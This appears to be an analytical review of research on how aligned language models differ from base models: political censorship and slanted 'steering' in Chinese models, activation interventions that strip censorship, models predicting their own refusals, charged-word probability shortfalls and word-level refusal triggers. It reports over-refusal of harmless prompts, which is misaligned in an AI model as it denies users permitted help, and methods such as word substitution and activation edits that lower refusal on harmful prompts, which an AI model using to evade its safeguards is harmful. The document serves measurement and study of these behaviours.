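The neutral question names its subject as explicitly as the provocative one, so this scale measures hostility while explicitness stays almost constant. The counterparts control for tone. If a model refuses the provocative prompt about Tiananmen but answers the provocative one about Kent State, hostile wording alone can't explain the refusal.

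### Refusals by model and by level

Frank tested nine open-weight models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters, eight from Chinese developers and one from Microsoft. Each model answered every prompt once. Another 16 prompts, in Chinese, cover the same eight topics, but only at the accusatory and provocative levels. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers for *steering* on a scale from 1 (a neutral account of established facts) to 5 (party talking points that deny those facts).

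| Model | Refused in English (of 32) | Refused in Chinese (of 16) | Steering score in Chinese, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | not given | 0 | 4.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0 | 2 | 3.54 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0 | 3 or 4 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0 | 3 or 4 | 1.83 |

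(For two models, Frank gives two Chinese refusal counts that differ by one.)

These counts combine all the intensity levels, and Frank describes the effect of intensity without giving numbers. Frank reports that Chinese models refuse based on topic, declining to discuss Tiananmen even when the question is neutral, whereas Phi-4-mini refuses only at the upper two levels.

The first claim is plausible. Qwen3-8B's four English refusals could have been responses to the four Tiananmen prompts, though they could also have been responses to four provocative prompts on different topics. A follow-up by the same author, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), supports the Tiananmen explanation. In that study, Qwen3-8B received prompts in 15 political categories and consistently refused only those on Tiananmen (eight out of eight). Its refusal rate across all categories was 8%.

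The counts don't support the claim about Phi-4-mini. The model refused no English prompts at any level, and the Chinese prompts include only the upper two levels, so its refusals could occur only at those levels. Testing the claim would require neutral and pointed prompts in Chinese.

The same gap affects comparisons between languages. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate is 12.5% in English and 25% in Chinese, but if all four English refusals were to accusatory or provocative prompts, the rate at those levels would be 25% in both languages. The four models that answered all 32 English prompts but refused some Chinese ones are better evidence that language affects refusals.

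### Detection and routing

Frank distinguishes between detecting a sensitive topic and routing it to a response. *Detection* means that the model's internal activations distinguish the topic from others. *Routing* is the learned, conditional step that links a detected topic to a way of responding, such as answering plainly, refusing or giving a slanted account. Frank infers routing from behaviour and interventions and doesn't claim to have located a separate module for it, although the follow-up study traced much of the step to a few attention heads.

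The usual test for detection is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Frank trained probes on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 controls, and they separated the two groups perfectly in all nine models. This result means very little, because probes for food versus technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also scored 100%. Qwen3-8B produces 4,096 activation values for each prompt, and with only 48 prompts, a classifier can nearly always find a combination of those values that splits the prompts into any two groups.

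Frank therefore also trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the real ones averaged between 91.7% and 100% in eight models. So the activations carry some general signal of political sensitivity. However, the test sets were tiny. The topic sizes given in the paper add up to only half of the 48 prompts. Scores such as 81% on Tiananmen (13 out of 16) suggest the actual sets were twice as large as described, but some would still have only a handful of prompts.

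One of three kinds of evidence for a separate routing step is the effect of language. GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed answers to all 32 English prompts, including the provocative ones about Tiananmen, but when prompted in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The model evidently has the information, and something about the Chinese prompts leads it to refuse. The prompt's language plays a role here similar to the persona's role in gating survey answers.

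Interventions on activations provide the second kind. Frank weakened the internal signal that separates political prompts from controls, then let four models answer. Three answered about the right events, but Qwen3-8B confused them, for example replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Frank concludes that one can remove the censorship from most models and leave their knowledge intact.

The intervention had a small effect on the panel of models. Among 32 human-coded answers, the number of accurate ones rose from 15 to 17 and the number of evasive ones fell from six to four. A cleaner repeat on Qwen3-8B, with separate prompts for tuning and testing, found almost no refusals after the intervention, but the model hadn't refused any of those test prompts beforehand either. The experiments are stronger evidence that a model can retain knowledge when its behaviour changes than that the intervention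 reliably removes censorship.

Finally, Frank points to Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model that refused none of the English prompts and about 6% of the Chinese ones. In Frank's view, the model detects political content but has no routing step to act on it. But the paper doesn't report Yi's steering scores or its results on held-out topics, the only informative probe test. Frank's main warning, that a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model answers neutrally, also applies to Yi.

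A split between recognising a problem and acting on it may not be limited to politics. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on questions with no valid answer.

### Steering that a refusal count misses

Suppose a model answers 16 questions about Chinese politics accurately, but after its developer trains it further, it leaves out deaths and calls protesters rioters. Neither version refuses any of the questions, so counting refusals would not reveal the change.

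Ranking the real models by refusals in Chinese is equally misleading. It makes the two Qwen3.5 models look the most open in the table and GLM-4-9B look more restricted. But Qwen3.5 has the worst possible steering score, while GLM-4-9B is close to neutral whenever it answers. Frank argues that Alibaba's models have moved from refusal to steering over three generations. However, refusals rose from one to four before dropping to zero, and four models of different sizes from one developer can't establish a general trend.

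Gemini, which assigned the steering scores, may label answers as politically slanted when they are merely incomplete. On a related task with 96 answers, it labelled 45% as evasive, while a human rater labelled only 16% that way. No human has checked the perfect steering score of 5.00. However, Gemini doesn't find slant everywhere, since it gave every model about 1.0 on the counterpart prompts about other countries. Human reviewers also found party framing in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers and in none of GLM-4-9B's, and a second rater largely agreed (Cohen's kappa 0.79). In a forum comment, Frank adds that developers have a commercial reason to prefer steering, because users dislike refusals.

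Steering can leave the refuse-or-comply part of KL(A‖B) at zero while the full divergence between next-token predictions is large. If both models refuse equally often, everything that post-training has changed is in how they answer. The change may not appear at the first token. A factual account and a slanted one can both begin "In June 1989" and diverge only when they describe what the soldiers did. Measuring only the first token would miss this change, as counting refusals would, because the models match on both.

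### Models that predict their own refusals

Frank collected one response per prompt, so the results can't show whether a model would respond differently if given the same prompt again. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, collected several responses per prompt and also asked the models to predict what they would do. The study uses 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, drugs, fraud and self-harm, at five levels of harm. Levels 1 and 2 are safe or merely edgy, Level 3 is "borderline", Level 4 is "likely harmful", and Level 5 contains plainly harmful requests from an existing test set. Level 3 has 100 requests, and the other levels have 50 each.

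Gondil wrote two paraphrases of every request, making three wordings of each. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, reported how confident it was and judged how harmful the request was. It then received the request in a new conversation with no record of the prediction. A classifier sorted the response into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted the first two as refusals. The four models produced 3,754 data points by the paper's count, but its per-model figures add up to 3,770.

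Accuracy is a poor summary of such predictions, because a cautious model that expects to refuse nearly everything can look bad even if it distinguishes the cases well. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. A *hit* is a refusal that the model predicted, and a *false alarm* is a predicted refusal that didn't happen. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

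c = −½ [ z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate) ]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. The *sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the predictions separate the requests a model refuses from those it answers, and a d′ of zero means they do no better than chance. The *criterion*, c, measures bias, and a negative value means the model leans towards predicting refusal.

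Take two hypothetical models that each refuse 50 requests out of 100.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Second model | 49 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 84% | 2.58 | −0.76 |

The second model distinguishes the two kinds of request as well as the first, and makes more mistakes because it predicts refusal too readily.

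Gondil's results include a real case of this. The last four columns show accuracy for requests grouped by how often the model refused them.

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c | Refused 0–20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
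| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

Llama's sensitivity is about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but Llama is nearly 16 points less accurate because it often predicts refusals that don't happen. All four models do worse on requests that they sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. Gondil interprets this as a loss of self-knowledge at the refusal boundary, but acknowledges that variable behaviour is harder to predict anyway.

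That second point may explain most of the drop. Each model responded once to each of three wordings, so a request in the 20–40% group was refused once and answered twice. Always predicting an answer would score 66.7% on this group, and GPT-5.2 scored 66.0%. The Claude models scored 8 to 12 points above that baseline, so they can partly predict which wording will trigger the refusal. In the 0–20% group, always predicting an answer would score 100%.

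The fall in d′ is even harder to interpret. Gondil reports that GPT-5.2's d′ drops from 1.78 on the safest group to 0.51 on the next. But if the model never refused a request in the safest group, that group has no hits or misses, so its hit rate is undefined. Gondil's correction for extreme rates, (hits + 0.5) / (refusals + 1), then sets the hit rate to 0.5 whatever the model predicted. Since z(0.5) is zero, d′ depends only on the false alarm rate. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 96.4% means a false alarm rate of 3.6%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8, close to the reported 1.78. That figure therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-5.2 tells refusals from answers, and the reported 71% drop has no clear meaning. The 0.51 does describe weak discrimination among the mixed requests, and the overall d′ values are unaffected.

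### The labelled middle and the measured boundary

The refusal rate was 0.3% at Level 3, which Gondil had labelled borderline, and 57% at Level 4, labelled "likely harmful". The refusal boundary therefore began at Level 4, where prediction errors were also more common. Claude Sonnet 4 mispredicted its own response to 9.0% of the Level 3 data points and 20.7% of those at Level 4, nearly always because it expected to refuse and then answered.

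The refusal boundary can span more than one level, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 had mixed outcomes on 75 requests, but Level 4 has only 50, so at least 25 must be at other levels. The two Claude models had mixed outcomes on 32 to 38 requests, and Llama on 18. Gondil attributes Llama's low number to its bias towards predicting refusal, but the grouping depends only on what the models did, so a bias in prediction can't affect that number.

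The refusal boundary also depends on how refusal is defined. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%. The predictions are the same in both cases, so at least 32% of its responses were partial refusals, in which a model typically declines one thing and offers another. Llama's accuracy hardly changes. A first-token measure based on a standard apology might work well on Llama and badly on GPT-5.2.

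The 57% at Level 4 is an average, so it does not show whether behaviour is least consistent in the middle of the scale. The model may refuse each request some of the time, or it may always refuse some requests and always answer the rest. Gondil favours something close to the second explanation, because each model had at most one request with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that whether a model will refuse a given request is rarely uncertain.

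That finding was almost inevitable because three responses can only give refusal rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, none of which lies between 40% and 60%. Even a request that a model refuses exactly half the time has a one in four chance of getting the same outcome on all three tries. Larsen ran each prompt 20 times and found many unstable prompts, but that count treated partial answers as a separate category. The mixed outcomes in Gondil's data could reflect varying responses to the same wording, differences between paraphrases, or both. Repeating each wording 20 times would separate these explanations.

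The two studies can't be placed on a common scale.

| | Frank | Gondil |
|---|---|---|
| What rises with the level | Hostility of the wording | Harm in the request |
| Prompts per level | 8 | 50 (100 at Level 3) |
| Subject across levels | One series per topic, with counterparts | Ten topics, separate requests |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 1 to each of 3 wordings |

On Frank's scale, the provocative prompt about Tiananmen is no more dangerous a request than the neutral one. If Chinese models do refuse by topic, the boundary lies between topics rather than between levels of intensity within a topic. On Gondil's scale, the request itself changes, so one would expect a boundary between levels.

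Frank's eight prompts per level would be too few for a curve in any case, because one changed response moves a rate by 12.5 percentage points. Frank screened other models with eight prompts about China and eight counterparts, then repeated the screen with 32 of each. The Chinese model Kimi-K2 had a censorship rate 88 points higher for the China prompts than for the counterparts in the first screen, and 9 points higher in the second. For Baidu's ERNIE, the difference went from −50 points to +74.

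### What the missing base models leave open

As in the two-outcome example, the divergence depends as much on the base model's refusal rate as on the aligned model's. If the aligned model refuses a request 57% of the time, the refuse-or-comply part of KL(A‖B) is 1.95 nats when the base model refuses it 1% of the time and 0.02 nats when the base model refuses it 48% of the time.

How inconsistently a model refuses also doesn't measure how far it diverges from the base model. If both models refuse half the time, each is as inconsistent as possible, yet their divergence over whether to refuse is zero. The divergence is large when the post-trained model nearly always refuses and the base model nearly always answers, although both behave consistently. Errors that peak at Level 4 are therefore not direct evidence that divergence peaks there. They only help locate the refusal boundary, where a study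 with both models should sample most densely.

If post-training mainly adds routing, as in Frank's account, a base model should detect sensitive topics about as well as its aligned version but respond to them differently. In another forum comment, Frank writes that probes for sensitive content generalise in base models and that refusal appears only after post-training. But the study's one declared base model, Llama-3.2-3B, was used only for probing and isn't among the models with held-out results. The claim about refusal, at least if it extends beyond politics, also conflicts with the fact that some base models refuse nearly half of harmful requests.

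In the follow-up study, the KL divergence between GLM-4-9B's next-token predictions on a sensitive prompt and on its matched control reaches 2.8 nats, even though the model doesn't refuse political questions in that study. Predictions can therefore change substantially with the topic without any refusal. However, this measurement compares two prompts in one model, and any two prompts about different events will call for somewhat different words.

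For steering, the base model matters even more. A model that has read a great deal of Chinese state media may repeat its account of 1989 without any post-training to that effect, and may do so mainly in Chinese, because that is the language of those texts. Frank's language effect could then begin in pretraining. To find out, one could write two answers to the same question x, matched in length and style, one factual (f) and one following the party line (p), and score both under both models:

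shift = [ ln A(p | x) − ln A(f | x) ] − [ ln B(p | x) − ln B(f | x) ]

A positive shift means post-training moved the model towards the party line. If p is more likely than the alternative by 6 log units in the aligned model and by 1 in the base model, the shift is 5, and most of the slant came from post-training. If the difference is 6 in both models, the shift is zero, and the slanted answer was already more likely before post-training.

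## The probability and influence of single charged words

A slanted account of an event can differ from a factual one by only a few words, such as "riot" instead of "protest". Base and aligned models may differ in how likely they are to write a *charged word* (one that is itself sensitive, such as a slur, a sexual term or a term for violence). They may also differ in how much a charged word in the prompt changes their likelihood of refusing. These two tendencies can vary independently, so a model could write "bomb" freely in a history essay and still refuse a harmless question about bath bombs.

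### A shortfall without a refusal

In April 2026 the website Morgin.ai published *Even "uncensored" models can't say what they want*, which has not been peer reviewed. According to llmmadness, in *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, the work grew out of a failed betting project. The team wanted to simulate briefings by Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, and bet on which words she would use. They fine-tuned an "uncensored" model, one altered so that it no longer refuses, on her speech, but it kept softening the charged word however much they trained it.

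The team calls this shortfall the *flinch*. It is the gap between the probability a word would have on grounds of fluency alone and the probability the model gives it. A benchmark on GitHub measures it with sentences in which the charged word is the obvious next token. One natural way to write the gap is as a difference of logarithms:

flinch(w | x) = ln E(w | x) − ln B(w | x)

E is the expected probability of word w after text x, and B is the probability the tested model assigns to that word. A flinch of 2.3 means that the model gives the word one-tenth of its expected probability.

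The article compares seven pretrained models from five laboratories. Its main finding is that models pretrained on safety-filtered data, without refusing anything, give charged words only a fraction of the probability that models pretrained on open data give them. The word categories include sexual terms, slurs, and words critical of China, America and Europe. Readers in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, noticed that sexual terms had the largest shortfall on the article's six-sided chart, and that Google's Gemma models had a larger shortfall on the anti-European words than on the anti-Chinese or anti-American ones.

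The European shortfall may exist because web text mentions anti-European subjects less often, rather than because developers filter them. One reader's examples of such subjects were Leopold, the Belgian king who ruled the Congo, and Amritsar, where British troops massacred a crowd in 1919. Developers seem unlikely to filter these names more strictly than criticism of China.

### Where the expected probability comes from

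The result depends on E, and fluency alone doesn't determine its value. The article's example is "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse", where the expected word is "deportation". As one reader understood the experiment, a fine-tuned version of Pythia, an open-data model, filled the blank with "deportation", while a fine-tuned version of Qwen chose "financial".

A next-token predictor has only the text before the blank, so it could predict "financial" even though the word makes no sense in the whole sentence. "The family faces immediate financial" could continue with "hardship". Another reader searched the web for the opening phrase and found it followed by "eviction", "grief", "challenges", "financial" and "uncertainty". A third gave Claude Opus 4.7 the whole sentence, and its answer was "eviction", with "deportation" also possible. So several words can fit even when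 the predictor has the text on both sides of the blank.

The article's expected probability comes from models pretrained on open data, such as the Pile, a large public text collection from 2020. The flinch therefore compares two models, and the score reflects every difference in how their developers trained them, including the date of the text, the share of news and forums in it, and the size of the network. The tokenizers may also differ. If one model stores "deportation" as a single token and the other begins it with "deport", the second model's first-token probability also covers "deported" and "deporting". A fair comparison has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the word.

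Another reader asked for a control: how large is the flinch for "sausage", "juice", "cauliflower" or "burrito"? If it isn't zero for food, zero is the wrong baseline for slurs. The correction is simple:

adjusted flinch = flinch(charged word) − average flinch(neutral words)

Suppose the open-data model gives "deportation" a probability of 0.20 and the filtered model gives it 0.02, a flinch of 2.30. If neutral words in equally predictable sentences are half as likely under the filtered model, their average flinch is 0.69. The adjusted flinch is then 1.61, a fivefold shortfall instead of a tenfold one. This adjustment matters in practice, since Giordani found that Qwen2.5-Coder's Instruct version gave lower probabilities even to answers about everyday tasks.

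One could also predict E from the tested model's own training text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined 1,314 checkpoints of base models with three architectures, all trained on the same web text. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' behavior on individual words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how well its meaning fits the context. A researcher could fit such a prediction on neutral words and see whether charged words fall below it. If they don't, the rarity of slurs in the training text is enough to explain their low probability; otherwise, something else is also lowering it.

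### Filtered pretraining data as a rival explanation

The article's claim matters here even though its measurements are rough. If the shortfall is already present in a base model, post-training can't be its cause. Let E now be the probability under an open-data base model, B under a filtered base model, and A under the aligned model trained from the filtered one. The total shortfall splits in two:

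ln E(w) − ln A(w) = [ ln E(w) − ln B(w) ] + [ ln B(w) − ln A(w) ]

The first bracket is the effect of pretraining, and the second is the effect of post-training. Comparing an aligned model with its own base model measures only the second. If the base model comes from another developer, the comparison measures the sum of both, and the effect of filtering the pretraining data may be mistaken for an effect of post-training.

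Filtering could also make the effect of post-training peak in the middle of a scale of explicitness. Filters remove the most explicit text most thoroughly, so a filtered base model would already give charged words a low probability at the explicit end, and post-training could lower it only a little further. The invented example below gives the probability of a charged word in a sentence that calls for it. The divergence calculations treat all other words as a single alternative.

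| | Mild | Borderline | Overt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Unfiltered base model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL(B‖A), unfiltered base | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Filtered base model | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| KL(B‖A), filtered base | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

The divergence rises steadily with explicitness when measured against the unfiltered base, but it peaks at the borderline level and almost vanishes at the overt level when measured against the filtered base. This peak appears even though no model in the example refuses anything. A researcher who found such a peak in real data could easily attribute it to the refusal boundary.

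The evidence that filtering causes the flinch is not very strong. The seven models come from five laboratories, and their training data differ in many ways besides safety filtering. Developers also filter for quality, which can remove pornography and forum quarrels even when safety is not the aim. Midtraining on instruction data, as in Olmo 3, can also bring an assistant's polite vocabulary into a base model. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same corpus, one with the safety filter and one without, and score both on the same sentences.

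Filtering the training text would at least explain the "uncensored" model. As one reader pointed out, a model that has seen little smut or hate speech can't write it fluently just because it stops refusing. The failed betting project is weak evidence for this, though, because the model would also have kept its old vocabulary if there were too few transcripts or the fine-tuning method was too weak.

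### Finding the words that moved

Test sentences can only measure words that somebody thought to test. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search the whole vocabulary instead. They run a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same general web text and subtract the logits of every token v at every position:

Δ(v | x) = z_tuned(v | x) − z_base(v | x)

One method compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning. At each position, it lists the K tokens whose logits increased most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. The most frequent tokens form a fingerprint of the fine-tuning. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may raise the logit of "cake" even in text unrelated to food.

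A positive Δ doesn't guarantee that the token became more probable. Writing Z for the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary, the softmax function gives

ln p_tuned(v) − ln p_base(v) = Δ(v) − ln( Z_tuned / Z_base )

The last term is the same for every token at a given position, so it doesn't affect their order, and ranking tokens within each position is safe. But a token's logit can rise while its probability falls, as happens to "cake" if its logit rises by 1 and all other logits rise by 2.

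Log differences are well suited to charged words because they show changes in the probability of very unlikely tokens. If post-training raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log-probability rises by 4.6, but the word adds only 0.0005 nats to KL(A‖B). Slurs and sexual terms are this rare at most positions in ordinary text, so a large relative change in their probability would barely affect a divergence.

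Kocher and colleagues tested the method on models whose narrow fine-tuning data they had diluted with up to twice as much pretraining text. At every dilution, the method found more tokens relevant to the hidden topic than an earlier method that compares internal activations, and a GPT-5 agent given the token list was better at identifying what the model had learned. In models with planted biases, one pass over the text found words related to about a third of the biases.

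One model had learned false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code. A version of the method that groups tokens that rise together put most of the cake words in one group and coding words in another. A third group was almost entirely fragments of capitalized words from the headings of the training documents. The tokens reflect both the format and the subject of the training documents, as the shifted tokens of Lin and colleagues did, and someone has to sort them by hand.

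Reversing the sign of Δ gives the tokens that training made less likely, which would help find words that an aligned model avoids. Ranking these tokens by the size of the fall would give rare words a better chance of appearing than in Bach and colleagues' count, which included every fall, however small. But random web text seldom reaches a point where a slur would come next, so sentences written to reach such a point are still useful. The method also currently requires both models to share a tokenizer. It therefore works for a base model and its aligned version, but not for most comparisons between base models from different laboratories, which would be needed to measure the pretraining part of a flinch.

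### Charged words in the prompt

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied how much refusal depends on individual words in a prompt rather than on what the prompt requests. They tested eight instruction-tuned models of up to 27 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B, Phi-4-mini and five sizes of Qwen3.5. Each model answered every prompt at least ten times. A judge model counted a response as a refusal if any sentence in it declined the request, even when the requested content followed.

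In one experiment, researchers took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one content word with a synonym that had no harmful association, leaving the request unchanged. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompts chosen because a model refused them would probably be refused somewhat less often on a second run anyway, but the control accounts for this. Replacing a word that had no influence changed the rate by at most 2 points.

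The *Defensive Refusal Bias* study reports a similar effect in cyber-defence, where security-sensitive keywords made models more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

Zhang and colleagues also added an unrelated harmful word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, which raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 points. Qwen3.5-4B refused more often even though, in a separate chat, it could often name the inserted word as the one that didn't belong.

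Substituting a word tests the effect of wording more cleanly than inserting one, because an inserted word probably changes the request. When Zhang and colleagues added ten strongly charged words, one at a time, to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, the refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words of the same length. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, which is a reasonable reading of, say, a request for a packing list that ends in a sexual term. Words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", lowered refusal, but the model then wrote its answer in that style, so these words also changed the task.

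### A score for every word

Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by appending each one to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refuses and measuring how far it moved the model's internal state along a direction associated with refusal. They measured the state just before the first output token, and had derived the direction from matched pairs of harmful and neutral words. Sexual terms, terms for rape and child abuse, slurs and words for violent crime rank highest, and words for a literary style rank lowest.

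The ranking of words is stable within one kind of prompt. Splitting the 48 prompts into halves gave two rankings with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. But on 40 harmless prompts that the model almost never refuses, the correlation with the original ranking was only 0.32, and "bomb" dropped from the 97th percentile to the 70th. So how charged a word is for a model depends partly on whether the rest of the prompt is already close to a refusal.

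The scores predicted behaviour on prompts that had not been used to compute them. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 words from across the table and appended each one to such prompts, which the model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, words from the bottom 1% lowered refusal by about 17 points and words from the top 1% raised it by about 37. The words' positions in the table had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their effects on refusal. For the other seven models, each with its own table, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

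Word effects are easy to see on prompts with a 50% refusal rate because of how log-odds convert to probabilities. A word that adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal, ln( p / (1 − p) ), raises the refusal rate from 50% to 73% on one prompt but only from 1% to 2.7% on another. A word with the same effect on log-odds for every prompt would therefore seem to matter most near the refusal boundary if its effect were measured in percentage points.

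Replacing the highest-scoring word in natural prompts also lowered refusal, by 5 to 29 points on harmless prompts from one collection. The smallest drop was in Llama, which had refused only 13% of those prompts originally. On harmful prompts, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points, and the measured harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 0.04, which suggests that many of the new answers were not harmful. Most of the effect came from removing the charged word. Substituting a random harmless synonym lowered refusal on the harmless prompts by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the lowest-scoring synonym lowered it by another 2 to 8.

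The eight models' rankings of words by influence partly overlap. Sixty words are in the top 1% of every table, far more than chance would produce. But the top 1% of the Qwen3.5-4B table contains about 716 words, so most of them are not in the top 1% for all the other models. Correlations between models' tables ranged from 0.29 to 0.81. Grading a prompt with a fixed list of charged words would therefore be too harsh for one model and too mild for another.

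Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, so, as they acknowledge, these results don't show that post-training creates the sensitivity. They suggest building the table at successive checkpoints of an alignment run. They also found that in Qwen3.5-4B, a word's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word as it enters the network, predicts its score with a rank correlation of 0.78. Embeddings take shape largely in pretraining, so the base model may already group these words together, and post-training may only connect the group to refusal. That would fit Frank's distinction between detection and routing.

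An average divergence between the two models could also miss a change in word sensitivity that users would notice. When Zhang and colleagues added half of the average harmful-word shift to Qwen3.5-4B's internal state, refusal on 256 harmless prompts rose by 5.8 points, but the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the change averaged 0.03 nats. Differences in how the two models open a reply can easily add more than that to the divergence.

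### Varying wording and content separately

On most scales of explicitness, the words get stronger as the request gets worse, so refusals rise for both reasons. Separating the two effects takes at least four versions of each prompt. The refusal rates in this example are invented.

| | Neutral word | Charged word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | "How do I stop a frozen program?" 1% | "How do I kill a frozen program?" 11% |
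| Harmful request | A request to enter someone's account secretly, using "get into": 60% | The same request, using "hack": 80% |

Someone using a two-level scale that ran from the top left to the bottom right would attribute the whole 79-point rise to explicitness. The charged word accounts for 10 of those points if the wording changes first, while the request is still harmless, and for 20 if the request changes first. But in log-odds, the word has a larger effect in the harmless request (2.5) than in the harmful one (1.0).

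A prompt's content can also change when no charged word is added or removed. Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases such as "without getting caught" from 57 harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, and refusal fell by 4 to 50 points. The phrase uses only ordinary words but reveals what the user intends, so deleting it changes the request. A scale that graded prompts by their vocabulary would not capture the difference.

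The same confusion of words with content can arise in experiments on base models. *Assert Don't Describe* tested whether features of writing style help a base model to predict aligned text afterwards. The large apparent effects of moral vocabulary and hedging disappeared once the comparison passages had matching vocabulary. Before that, the passages with moral vocabulary also happened to contain more words related to alignment.

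Neutral synonyms are hardest to find for the most explicit words. In about a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues could find no synonym that kept the meaning and lost the association with harm. Their examples are "self-harm", "sexual" and "bomb". For these subjects, the cell with a harmful request and a neutral word may have to stay empty. The cell with a harmless request and a charged word is easier to fill, for example with a question about the opening hours of a bomb-disposal museum, and it at least shows how much refusal the word causes on its own.

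Both the base model and the aligned model would have to answer all the versions, because a base model may react to the words too. With L for the log-odds of refusal, the part of the word's effect that post-training added is

[ L_A(charged) − L_A(neutral) ] − [ L_B(charged) − L_B(neutral) ]

Suppose the aligned model refuses the two harmless requests in the table 11% and 1% of the time, and the base model refuses them 5% and 1% of the time. The effect of "kill" is then 2.50 in the aligned model and 1.65 in the base model, so about two-thirds of the aligned model's sensitivity to the word would have existed before post-training.

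## What training data near the boundary teaches

The examples and scoring of answers used in post-training make a model more sensitive to particular words or subjects. If the model's predictions do diverge most from the base model's near the refusal boundary, this may be because developers put most of their safety examples there. Developers may want a thousand comparisons on questions that could come from a locksmith or a burglar, far more than they need to decide whether a model should help with a burglary. The extra training would then move the model's predictions further on such prompts than on others.

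There is little public evidence on where training examples lie relative to the refusal boundary. The mathematics of preference training and the few experiments that varied the data suggest that examples near the boundary mostly determine where refusal starts and how abruptly. They seem to have less influence on how far the aligned model moves from the base model.

### What the public datasets contain

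The best-known open preference dataset is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) collection from 2022. *SEAL* (2024) classified the answers in 160,800 pairs from this collection by feature. It found that refusals make up 4.8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so overall a refusal is preferred about as often as it is rejected. Preferred answers are more often harmless (94.2% against 89.5%) and helpful (78.2% against 70.3%). These averages are consistent with a sharp boundary, where refusals are preferred for harmful requests and rejected for harmless ones, but also with no clear boundary. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the same collection, cites earlier work in which training on these preferences could make a model refuse benign prompts. This would be less likely if the preferences clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

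Later datasets deliberately include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. According to *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), WildJailbreak has 50,050 openly harmful requests and harmless ones that share their keywords or sensitive topics. It also has 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,710 harmless prompts that look like them. *Tulu 3* (2024) uses both kinds of prompts, harmful and harmless, to test whether its models refuse unsafe requests and still answer benign ones.

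Some recipes use preference pairs to discourage both unsafe responses and over-refusals. For harmful prompts, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) marks a safe response as chosen and an unsafe one as rejected. For safe prompts, the chosen response is an ordinary answer and the rejected one is an over-refusal, which the developers produce by instructing a model to refuse. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) examined 481 pairs, of which 465 have a clear winner. In most of those, a helpful answer is preferred to an unjustified refusal, and in a smaller group, a justified refusal is preferred to harmful help.

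These descriptions give the subject of a prompt and whether it is harmful, but not its distance from the refusal boundary. That distance depends on the model, so measuring how much of a dataset lies near the boundary would require running the model on every training prompt several times. Harm categories, such as the 14 in *BeaverTails* (2023), can't replace those runs.

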